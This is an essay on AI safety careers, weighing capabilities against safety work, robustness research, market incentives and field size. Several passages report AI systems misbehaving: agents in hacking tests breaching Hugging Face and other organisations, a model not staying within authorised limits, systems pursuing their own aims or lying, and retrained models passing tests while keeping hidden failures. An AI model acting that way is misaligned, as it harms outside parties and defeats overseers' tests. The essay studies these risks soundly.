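Expert 9's claim needs much stronger assumptions. Someone who moves from pure capabilities work to pure safety work adds one unit of safety and avoids a cost of 0.11, so the time they buy increases their impact by 11%. For it to double their impact, each unit of capability would have to cost a whole unit of preparation, which means that S + G would have to equal C. With the same S and C, G would have to be 4,800, so that the passing of time prepared the world eight times as much as all the safety researchers do. Someone who shares Expert 3's view might accept that. (Expert 9 may only have meant that the choice helps in two ways, which is true as long as S + G is positive.)

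Expert 9 also argues that AI is a small field in which top researchers account for a large share of progress. This would support Expert 9's case if a person were about nine times as productive at capabilities work as at safety work. But if they are nine times as productive at both, the bonus is still 11%, because exceptional talent makes the choice matter more without making the time gained a larger share of the total effect.

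### Why the kind of capabilities work matters

The average job has zero net effect, even if no individual job does. Expert 6 thinks c varies so much between projects that we can infer little about whether one is good or bad from the label "capabilities". Bottleneck work, chiefly on making large models cheaper to train, matters most for timing. Examples include better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training), training with less precise arithmetic, and better hardware. Such work has less effect if the method suits only today's chips or if others are doing much the same thing.

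Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 people do bottleneck work and produce 90% of the capability that brings danger closer. Each of them adds 8.1 units of capability, and each of the other 5,400 adds only 0.1. Suppose also that everyone adds 0.1 units of safety and that G is zero. The bottleneck researchers net −0.8 each and everyone else nets about +0.09, so the average is still exactly zero. Making up for a year of bottleneck work would take nearly eleven months in the safety job, while a year spent on tumour scans would do a little good. Even if the scans contributed nothing to safety, the harm would be only about 0.01.

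Following this pattern, Expert 6 advises against bottleneck work, even for people who would learn a lot from it, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or they take careful steps to limit the harm. Expert 6 thinks machine learning theory and practical applications need much less scrutiny, because their effects on the problem they address and on the person's career probably matter more than their effect on AGI, and that students shouldn't worry about their projects at all. Expert 6 is uncertain even about the worst category, published bottleneck work, calling it "probably net harmful, but not obviously so".

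A rare discovery could matter far more than any normal job. Expert 11 thinks capabilities work at a large company can be worthwhile, but they think revealing an insight that would bring AGI forward by six months, even to one's employer, would probably do harm. In the model, AGI arriving six months sooner means 300 fewer units of safety work.

Indirect effects can also be large, because a successful product encourages others to invest. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) guessed that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. The commenter hadn't thought about it much, but was willing to suppose that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by 2–5%. Losing one to four weeks would mean 12 to 46 fewer units of safety work in the imaginary field. That is a large loss from one product,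 but many people built ChatGPT, and it was probably the most influential AI product of its decade.

Applied work as a whole has become harder to treat as harmless since Expert 6 gave this advice. One commenter on Soares's post thought that scaling and work on making agents pursue goals were almost the only capabilities work that shortened timelines. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes most of the current progress to general-purpose models and the software that turns them into agents. Coding agents now bring in much of the money that pays for further progress, and they help engineers build the next models. Someone who makes a coding agent work for longer without help may therefore have a fairly high c even if they never train a large model, while the person improving a scan-reader still has a low one.

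### Could faster progress reduce the risk?

Some people think the arrival of powerful AI could be less dangerous if it came earlier, usually because of a *hardware overhang*. This is a stock of computing power that AI developers could use for much larger models but aren't yet using. If research slows while factories keep making chips, someone might later make a discovery and immediately run it on an enormous amount of hardware. Capabilities would then jump, and people would have little time to study nearly dangerous systems before they had to deal with dangerous ones. Faster research now would use up the hardware as it arrived, so capabilities would grow more gradually.

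Expert 6 makes a similar argument about money. If companies are already spending heavily on training by the time AGI is close, they can't suddenly spend a hundred times more. The world would then have longer with models just short of AGI, which would draw attention to alignment, make experiments more informative and give institutions time to adapt. Expert 6 adds that these benefits are limited, since not all alignment research needs the most capable models and the alignment community is growing anyway.

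*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the three reasons in its title for wanting a technology to come more slowly. The overhang argument is about gradualness, while the model above measures only distance from now. But the formula can still show how strong the argument needs to be. If waiting makes the situation worse, G is negative. At −600 it cancels out the safety research, so pure capabilities work is harmless and the average job nets +0.1. For pure capabilities work to do good, each year of waiting would have to do more harm than a year of the whole field's safety research undoes. That is a strong claim, though not an absurd one, especially if the field's safety research achieves little.

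It is also unclear whether slowing down leads to a jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that restricts the computing power used for training. It concludes that rapid progress follows only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A government could avoid the jump by relaxing the restriction gradually.

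*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects that people can't use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities, which brings AGI closer. One commenter replied that this doesn't rebut the argument, because everyone agrees that faster progress has a downside and the question is whether it also has a benefit. Another said that using up an overhang is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly do it anyway and doing it early doesn't lead to more spending or further discoveries. ChatGPT's effect on investment suggests that the second condition is hard to meet.

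Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the argument altogether. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call racing ahead suicidal because people are too far from solving alignment. On that view, a few more years with nearly dangerous systems wouldn't be enough, so it isn't worth giving up time to make progress more gradual.

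The hardware situation has also changed. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out, mostly for video games, and could easily have switched that capacity to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold. Demand has grown even faster, and rents for four-year-old chips have recently been rising when they would normally fall. Someone who took a capabilities job in 2021 could say that it helped use up idle hardware, but little is left now. An overhang could build up again if AI development slowed sharply while chip factories kept expanding, though one person turning down a job won't cause that.

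Another argument for speed is that fewer organisations would be building AGI at the critical time, which might make it easier for them to agree on precautions. Expert 4 lists this among several effects of shorter timelines, but thinks the good and bad effects are of similar size. Waiting may not add competitors if they have to match the leading models, because the rising cost of doing so keeps their number low. Second Thoughts reports that only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model now requires, and that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace. If danger instead begins at a fixed level of capability, waiting favours new competitors, because the cost of reaching any given level has been falling about tenfold a year and more developers can afford it each year. However, Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers are relying substantially on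 American models, so they might slow down too if the leaders did.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the field's output as constant, but AI progress builds on itself. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that a small step forward now can therefore have much larger effects later. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery today brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, which is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the discovery at today's pace. The commenter is right about the date, but the lost safety work comes from the last stretch before the danger. If the field is then doing ten times as much safety work a year, the same hour and a half loses ten times as much safety work. Safety work may build on itself too. If it does so at the same rate, a unit added today is also worth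 ten times as much by then, and the average job's net effect is zero again.

Capabilities also need calendar time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that very large data centres usually take several years to build and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, and an extra engineer can't do much to shorten either. Suppose this construction adds as much capability each year as all the field's researchers do. One person's work then brings the danger forward by half as much. With G at zero, the average job nets +0.05, and with G at 600 it nets zero again. So calendar time counts against general work only if safety depends on it more than capabilities do.

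The formula also treats safety and capability as separate quantities that can be added together. Expert 6 points out that some capabilities work makes new alignment research possible, including methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, which would increase S. The job's s and c measure what the job produces, which may be more than the difference one person makes if someone else would have taken it.

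Finally, the model counts only how well prepared the world is and puts no value on time itself. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows how much this can matter by considering what happens if all progress comes a year earlier. If an outside event such as an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at a later, probably better, quality. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year without gaining one. Anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction has the second case in mind, so for them a speed-up is slightly bad even if it leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

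Faster progress looks better if powerful AI would remove other dangers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as one where countries could start a nuclear war at any time. Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology. The model covers only the transition to powerful AI, but an earlier safe transition could also shorten the world's exposure to state risks.

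People alive today have another reason to want faster progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from 2026, assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If only their expected years of life count, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is more than 40. Launching after a delay can be better than both. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. These results leave out future generations, who are the main concern of many people worried about extinction.

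Christiano also thought faster AI looked reasonably good for people and animals over the next hundred years, and said its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out only in the long term. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the value of an average job, if one of them cares mainly about people alive now.

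## Which safety problems need people who work on them deliberately?

To do more good than the average job does, a person needs to know which problems other people will solve anyway. In the 2019 interview, Christiano distinguished the failures most likely to send civilisation in a bad direction from those that immediately stop a system from being useful or earning money. Companies will work on the failures that cost them money whether or not anyone there cares about the long run.

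Christiano's example was communication. Getting a machine learning system to understand what you want is hard, and he compared it to predicting when he would be happy with what the system had done. An assistant that is bad at this is hardly worth paying for, so its developer has to improve it. He was more worried about later systems that understand quite well what he wants but aren't trying to help him get it. Such a system might satisfy its customers for years, as long as doing what they asked also suited its own aims, and its sales would look the same as those of a system that was trying to help.

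### Would a company fix it anyway?

Christiano's rule is to favour problems that don't have to be solved to make AI systems economically useful in the short term. He agreed that a lot of commercially valuable work also helps directly with the long run, and he thought there was a reasonably good chance that everything would be fine without any help from people who worry about AI risk. But he also saw a chance in the tens of percent that humanity would mishandle AI and lose most of the value of the future. Extra people can do most about the part of that risk that companies have little reason to reduce.

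A company can also lose its incentive to fix a problem before the problem is solved. Suppose a company sells an agent that manages other firms' computer systems, and one in every ten million uses causes an accident that costs the company $10,000 and other people $1 million in total. With 100 million uses a year, there are ten accidents, which cost the company $100,000 and other people $10 million. Preventing them for $1 million a year would lose the company money, although the benefit to the world would be about ten times the cost.

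So it is better to apply the rule to a particular failure than to a whole field, by asking whether the company responsible would find out about the failure and lose enough from it to have a reason to fix it. Robustness research is a good example, because the answers are very different for different parts of it.

### Kohli's three methods

Testing a model on held-back examples measures its average performance well but is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses. If it failed exactly that often, the chance of getting through n random tests without a failure would be:

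0.999999ⁿ

For a million tests this is about 37%, so a million tests without a failure would be weak evidence. It falls to 5% at about 3 million tests, so she needs about that many without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A speech recogniser could get through 3 million tests quickly, but an agent whose tasks take an hour each would need about 340 years of running time, though many copies could share it. The tests must also resemble real use, because 3 million recordings of healthy speakers wouldn't show what happens when someone has a heavy cold.

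*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes three better methods, all of which check a system against a list of specifications as well as a data set.

*Adversarial testing* means searching for the inputs on which a system does worst. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli compared it to exams such as the SAT or GRE that choose the next question according to how you answered the last one. Kohli and colleagues tried two versions on agents that had learned by trial and error. In one, they searched directly for situations in which the agent earned the least reward. In the other, a second model learned from experience which situations were likely to cause failure, and the researchers concentrated their tests there. In minutes, they found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Some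 agents whose average performance in mazes matched that of people could not find the goal in some surprisingly simple ones.

A search for failures may find none because the search was weak. Many image models looked robust against weak attacks and then got almost nothing right against stronger ones. Christiano pointed out that whoever does the searching has to think of the right kind of case, and nobody will think of every kind.

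*Training against specifications* tries to prevent failures rather than find them. Engineers calculate an upper limit on how badly the model could break a specification across a range of inputs, then train the model to lower that limit as well as to give correct answers. This works only if they can calculate the limit quickly and can tell how it changes when they adjust the model's parameters. On two standard collections of small images, the method reduced the highest error rate that any attacker could cause, compared with the best earlier results.

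*Formal verification* aims to prove that a model meets a specification for every input in a range. Kohli said that all the computation in the universe wouldn't be enough to check the inputs one by one, even for a network that reads handwritten digits. He instead describes the whole range at once, much as six flat surfaces can enclose the infinitely many points in a room.

A single unit of a network is enough to show the idea. Suppose it takes two inputs, a and b, and its output is max(0, 2a − b), which means 2a − b or zero, whichever is larger. Let a be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The output is smallest when a is as small as possible and b as large as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

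smallest output = (2 × 0.4) − 0.4 = 0.4

largest output = (2 × 0.6) − 0.2 = 1.0

With two short sums, the engineer has therefore shown that the output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0 for infinitely many inputs. If the specification requires the output to stay below 1.1, she has proved that it always will and doesn't need to run any tests.

In a real network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next, which can make the calculated ranges too wide. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, 2a), which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts it from the first unit's output. Going by the ranges alone, the result could be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.2. But the 2a in one unit cancels the 2a in the other, so the result is −b, which lies between −0.4 and −0.2. The result therefore satisfies a specification that it must never be positive, but this can't be proved from the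 ranges alone, because they allow a to be 0.6 in one unit and 0.4 in the other at the same time. These overestimates can build up over many layers. Kohli and colleagues add further constraints to tighten the ranges, but they describe their method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it can't prove everything that is true.

All three methods need a specification, and Kohli expected writing one to be harder than checking that a system meets it. He gave the example of telling someone that a car has four wheels and can drive itself, and having them point at a child on a four-wheeled scooter. An engineer can write "the output stays below 1.1" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do that for "the system is trying to help", so these methods can't yet deal directly with the failure that worries Christiano most.

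### Is robustness worth prioritising?

Christiano was nevertheless "pretty psyched" about adversarial testing, adversarial training and verification. He imagined people delegating a great deal of work to many AI systems in situations where they could not recover from a catastrophic failure. Ordinary training uses only the cases that developers have met or generated so far, so it does nothing to rule out a catastrophe in a new kind of case. He thought this problem mattered in the short term and perhaps even more in the long term.

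This is a problem for a simple version of his rule, because companies want robust products. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains why they may still do too little. Companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for rare events outside anyone's experience. For example, a self-driving car has to obey stop signs, but not one printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. By 2021, developers had collected enormous amounts of driving data without solving such cases, and roads are simpler than many environments that future systems will work in.

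They also give an example of commercial pressure overriding safety even though failure was extremely bad for business. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that robustness matters for alignment. When developers train a model to get high scores from another model, as in learning from human feedback, the training is in effect a search for inputs on which the scoring model makes mistakes, like the search an attacker would run. If the scoring model isn't robust, the model being trained can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of doing what people wanted. Aligning powerful systems with a learned score therefore requires a scoring model that stays accurate even when a very capable system is trained to maximise its scores.

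Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, is much less enthusiastic about research on robustness to unfamiliar situations. The post scores ten areas by how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Robustness gets 1/10 for helpfulness, compared with 8/10 for interpretability, though it gets 4/10 for what a worried researcher could learn from it. The helpfulness score is low because Critch expects companies to use progress in robustness mostly to release more AI products sooner, and thinks researchers in the area seldom consider deeply how those products will affect society. Critch rated the area's neglect at 5/10 for 2015 and 3/10 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1/10 by 2030, because robustness is essential for selling AI products.

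Christiano challenged the first reason in the comments. He thought Critch might be assuming that companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches some fixed level. If they do, better robustness research changes only the release date. Christiano found it more plausible that companies consider reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when the total is high enough. Critch confirmed that he was assuming a fixed level, and argued that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

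An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A system starts with 40 points each for reliability and speed, and gains 5 points a year in both. Christiano's company releases it when its two scores total 100, and Critch's releases it when reliability reaches 50. Then a researcher makes a discovery that immediately adds 10 points to reliability.

| Company's rule | Discovery? | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
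|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 100 (Christiano) | No | After 2 years | 50 | 50 |
| Total of 100 (Christiano) | Yes | After 1 year | 55 | 45 |
| Reliability of 50 (Critch) | No | After 2 years | 50 | 50 |
| Reliability of 50 (Critch) | Yes | At once | 50 | 40 |

Compared with a world without the discovery, Christiano's rule leads to a more reliable system a year earlier, while Critch's leads to an equally reliable system two years earlier. Because the system arrives sooner even under Christiano's rule, someone who thinks lost time does great harm could accept his rule and still doubt that the discovery was worth making.

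Critch is probably closer to the truth about failures that a company can measure before release. The company has a reason to wait until such a failure is rare enough for its customers, and little reason to wait any longer. But a failure that nobody can detect won't delay the release, so a method that reveals it could make the released system safer under either rule.

Critch's own post shows why such methods matter. Critch considers an operation that people will perform a million times, such as handing a task over to an AI system, and that must never lead to disaster. To be even 55% sure that all million will be safe, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. Establishing that with 95% confidence by random testing would take about 5 million runs without a failure. Critch then asks how a thousand safe runs in a controlled setting could show that the operation would be safe a million times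 in a changing world. Christiano replied that this is basically what robustness research is trying to find out. He suggested that Critch might think the research makes little progress on the question, or that it is the easy part of the problem.

A deeper disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Critch worries less about a single system that disobeys its user than about many systems that each do what some company or person wants but together produce a result nobody wants. Critch therefore rates research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable 8/10 for helpfulness, and expected its neglect to fall only to 5/10 by 2030. The 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value, is a small example. By the commercial-incentive test, such problems need deliberate work, because no single company's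 customers would think to complain about them.

### How have the forecasts held up?

In 2020, Critch rated the neglect of preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) at 1/10 and predicted it would fall to zero by 2030, because companies need to know what their customers like. That forecast looks very good so far, since learning from human feedback is now a standard part of building a chat model.

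The forecast for robustness has done well for ordinary variation, where *Safetywashing* found robustness rising almost in step with accuracy. It has done worse for deliberate attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences for language models. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of them, but stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of agents found no clear sign that more capable models resist manipulation better.

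This doesn't refute Critch, who was scoring robustness to changing circumstances rather than to attackers, and whose forecast has four years left to run. But a company whose agent reads its customers' email has an obvious reason to stop strangers from manipulating the agent by sending it messages. Companies still don't have a solution, which suggests that commercial demand is more reliable at getting people to work on a problem than at getting it solved.

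"Neglected" can mean two things. Critch calls an area neglected if it has made too little technical progress compared with what is needed. In a follow-up to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* written for people worried about extinction, Hendrycks mostly judges neglect by how many people work on a problem. By that measure, adversarial robustness is hardly neglected, even though progress is slow. Someone choosing a career needs to know both, because a crowded field that is stuck may need a new idea more than another researcher.

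### Problems with less of a market

The follow-up rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). It also discusses whether general progress in AI helps with it.

| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Tractability | Effect of general progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping models from gaining more power than a task needs | 3 | 3 | 2 | Probably makes it worse |
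| Getting models to assert only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 | Little evidence that it helps |
| Finding hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | 3 | 2 | 2 | None known |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs and events | 3 | 2 | 2 | Helps somewhat |
| Resisting attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | Barely helps |
| Understanding how models work inside | 3 | 1 | 1 | Models have become harder to understand |

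The ratings are several years old, and Hendrycks expected honesty to become less neglected soon, but the reasoning behind them is less dated. Honesty here means not saying things the model "knows" to be false, which is narrower than being right. A model that knows more will make fewer mistakes, which customers will pay for, but it may also become better at lying when it gains something by doing so. Ordinary product work should therefore improve accuracy much more reliably than honesty.

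Limiting the power that models gain does best on Christiano's test, since companies have a reason not to solve this problem. A model that avoids gaining power has fewer ways to complete a task, which makes it less valuable to a business and even less valuable to an army. But this also shows a weakness in the test, because a solution that nobody wants to buy may go unused.

Critch's partial answer is that governments are reluctant to require something that looks technically impossible, and a company can resist a rule for years by arguing that nobody knows how to comply. That argument is much weaker if researchers have already published a method. On this view, some of the most useful safety research prepares for rules that governments will want in ten or thirty years. The research can be useful without a market at the time, but only if a government eventually makes a sensible rule. One commenter,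 Daniel Filan, pointed out that many governments don't, because established firms capture their regulators or because voters and officials know little about what they are regulating.

This could also justify some of the robustness research that Critch scored low. Rohin Shah, another commenter, observed that most such demands will be vague, such as a demand that AI systems be fair. Researchers would first have to work out which behaviour counts as fair and train the system to behave that way. They would then need robustness research to make sure it did so in every situation, not just the ones they had tried.

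### Does the market now fix alignment failures?

In 2019, Christiano could assume that misalignment would hardly affect sales, because few products had enough freedom for the wrong aims to matter much. Agents have changed that, because a business that lets one use its email, files and payment systems will care very much whether it keeps to its task. Critch already thought in 2020 that progress in alignment would mostly help companies release powerful systems sooner. If that is right, alignment is becoming another problem that commercial work will solve.

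Two recent decisions support this view. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is close to a textbook alignment failure, and it stopped the release of a flagship product. A month earlier, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Few safety organisations have that many technical staff in total, so one management decision can outweigh many individual career choices.

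But both decisions came after things had gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The companies did respond, and most industries become safer by learning from accidents. But that works as long as the accidents are small enough to learn from, and people worried about extinction fear one that would be too large.

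It is also hard to tell how much of this the market caused. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity may have mattered as much as lost sales, and so may the staff's own beliefs. Customers already ask for most of the work that Anthropic's engineers moved to. Security and privacy are important, but even a perfectly secure system can have the wrong aims.

The more serious limit is that companies can act only on what they find. Nisan, a commenter on Critch's post, said he would believe the market could handle alignment if passing an internal product review and not immediately provoking lawsuits were enough to show that a system wouldn't end the world, but he didn't think they were. A failure that the tests miss doesn't block a release, and it doesn't make the news until it does damage. The cases that become public therefore make the tests look better than they are.

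Suppose companies develop 100 models, ten have a serious alignment failure, and tests catch nine of the ten. If the companies shelve those nine, they release 90 sound models and one with a serious failure. If they instead retrain the nine until they pass the tests, and in three of them the failure remains in a form the tests can't detect, they release all 100 models, four of which have a serious failure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from another industry, in which Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but training a model to pass a test can have a similar result without anyone intending it.

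In this example, companies already have a strong reason to fix the nine failures they know about, and plenty of engineers who can do it. They have much less reason to look for the tenth, because if they found it they would lose a product that seems to work. Someone worried about AI risk would probably do more good by finding ways to detect that failure, or to tell a real fix from one that only makes the model pass the test, than by helping to get the other nine models ready for sale.

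## Where does one more skilled person have the greatest effect?

Someone who looks for failures that companies miss may find few others doing the same. Her effect still depends on how many people already work in the field, whether anyone has time to supervise her, and who would have taken the job if she hadn't. Researchers have counted some of these things, but the evidence for the rest is mostly employers' opinions.

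### How many people work on AI safety?

According to a public count from September 2025, the field has the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An earlier count by the same person gave about 300 and 100 for 2022.

The method was to list every organisation known to work on safety, look at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guess how many people there work on safety full time. The original list included Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Two published versions of the count give technical totals of 604 and 620.

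Most of the errors probably make the total too low. A list of safety organisations misses academics who study safety under another name and company staff who work on it part of the time. Readers noticed that Chinese groups were missing. The count includes ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated 18. A few entries are too high. One research centre is counted as 25 people, but a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of them should count. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the latest count was too low by a similar margin. If so, the technical field had 900 to 1,200 people in 2025.

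There seems to be no careful count of people working on AI safety in 2026. In April of that year, organisers of a training programme wrote of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but didn't explain the figures. Conference papers offer another measure. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences, and labelled 0.3% of those from 2019 and 8.3% of those from 2026 as AI safety. The exact shares are therefore rough. Known safety organisations or funders had backed 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose backing could be checked. Most of the growth in published safety research therefore seems to come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

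General machine learning employs far more people than AI safety. CSET (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026. It trained a classifier to recognise jobs that involve designing, training or deploying such systems, so the estimate excludes people who only use AI tools at work. It includes frontier researchers, people who adapt models for ordinary firms, and probably some safety researchers.

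These developers outnumber the 600 safety researchers by about 865 to 1, or by about 170 to 1 if there are 3,000 safety researchers. Among the 2026 conference papers, papers on other topics outnumber safety papers by only 11 to 1. How neglected safety looks therefore depends on whether it is compared with these developers or with other research topics.

### What one more person adds

People usually do the most promising work first, so each extra person in a field tends to add less than the last. A common way to model this is to assume that a field's value grows with the logarithm of its size:

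value of the field = V × ln N

value of one more person ≈ V/N

N is the number of people in the field, and V measures how much good the field can do. Each doubling of the field is worth about 0.7V, so growing from 600 people to 1,200 does as much good as growing from 300 to 600. If V hasn't changed since 2022, one more technical safety researcher added about twice as much then as in 2025. But V may well have risen, because the systems that researchers study have become much more powerful.

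The formula also applies to the choice between safety work and general machine learning. Suppose V is ten times as large for general machine learning, so that doubling that field would do ten times as much for safety as doubling the safety field. If general machine learning also has a hundred times as many people, one more person there does only a tenth as much for safety as one more person in the safety field. Someone choosing between the two would have to be ten times as productive in general machine learning to do equal good.

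The table shows how this result changes with the comparison group and with V. Ten times is generous for V, since the estimate put academia's accidental contribution about equal to the dedicated researchers' contribution.

| Comparison | Size relative to the safety field | Productivity needed if V is ten times as large | Productivity needed if V is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |
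| US AI developers and 600 safety researchers | 865 times | 86 times | 865 times |
| US AI developers and 3,000 safety researchers | 173 times | 17 times | 173 times |
| Conference papers in 2026 | 11 times | 1.1 times | 11 times |

The two kinds of work are less equal than they appear in the last row, because conference papers cover only a small part of machine learning and V would therefore be smaller for them as well. In the other rows, few people could make up the difference by being better suited to general work. People are often twice as productive at one kind of job as at another, but rarely seventeen times.

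These results depend on the logarithm, which is an assumption that nobody has tested for AI safety. A more flexible model lets a 1% increase in people raise a field's value by e%. One more person then adds:

e × (total value of the field)/N

If e is the same in both fields, and general machine learning has ten times the value of safety and a hundred times the people, a person must still be ten times as productive there as in safety to have the same effect. If e is 0.5 in general machine learning and only 0.1 in safety, twice as productive is enough. So the comparison could change a lot if the safety field is bad at making use of new people.

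One more skilled person might have an unusually large effect in AI safety. The field is young, so a newcomer can start an organisation that employs others or build a tool that everyone in the field uses. Apollo Research, for example, grew out of a training programme and had 19 staff in the 2025 count. Growth also lets people specialise, so the 700th researcher may add more than the 70th did.

A shortage of supervisors has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise four juniors, and 600 juniors want to work in the field. There are only 400 places, so another junior who gets one adds only whatever she does better than the person she displaces. Another senior researcher adds her own work and makes room for four more juniors. The formula V/N gives both newcomers the same value, which would be badly wrong here.

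### What employers say they lack

MATS is a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. In early 2024 it interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, about what kinds of researcher the field needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses these anonymous interviews to distinguish three types. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. *Connectors* develop new theories and work out how to test them. *Amplifiers* know enough to follow the research but mainly make other people more productive, often by managing them.

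Nearly everyone wanted Iterators. Safety teams at frontier companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most because the founder usually supplied the ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Few wanted another Connector unless the person had a strong record, though many aspiring Connectors were applying to programmes like MATS.

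At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was a major obstacle to growth, even where money was available, because each can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers. Employers therefore wait for candidates who need little supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would do too much damage. A few large organisations had time to supervise more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

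80,000 Hours' career guide, *AI safety technical research*, similarly says that safety jobs are hard to get mainly because there are too few managers. It also calls the field highly neglected, though it relies on the 2022 estimate of 300 people.

In April 2026, people who run training programmes argued that a shortage of generalists was limiting the field more than a shortage of researchers. They defined generalists as people who manage programmes, run organisations or found new ones. They had spoken to about 30 senior people in the field and reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies could attract hundreds of applications, but often no more than five came from people who met the basic requirements. They also counted about 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and seven other programmes, which would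 train about 300.

They were launching a training programme for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They said that generalists were harder to find, but deliberately didn't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. MATS has a similar interest in its studies' conclusion that the field needs well-trained people, because it trains researchers. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, he said MATS hadn't formally checked.

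Still, the groups agree that experienced people who can manage others are scarce, which is some evidence that they are. Better evidence would be how long vacancies stay open and how much employers raise salaries to fill them.

Workers of one type can also be scarce even if the field doesn't need many of them. In a discussion of the 2024 study, someone guessed that new safety teams would need five to ten Iterators for every one or two Amplifiers. Most of the jobs may therefore be in research, even if management jobs are harder to fill.

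Training programmes can respond to a shortage too. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the easiest way to make progress in building the field, and MATS (2026) has since added a track for founders and field-builders. Experienced people are also trying to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on interviews with 18 professionals who were making serious efforts to change careers. Someone who spends three years retraining for the role that is hardest to fill in 2026 may find that many others have trained for it too.

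For someone with machine learning skills, the most promising option is probably research management. A manager who makes a team of six researchers 20% more productive adds the equivalent of 1.2 researchers. That would be a good reason for a competent researcher with a talent for managing people to do less research of her own. But a bad manager can just as easily make the team 20% less productive, so it is a poor reason for someone who dislikes management to take it up.

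### How hard is it to get in?

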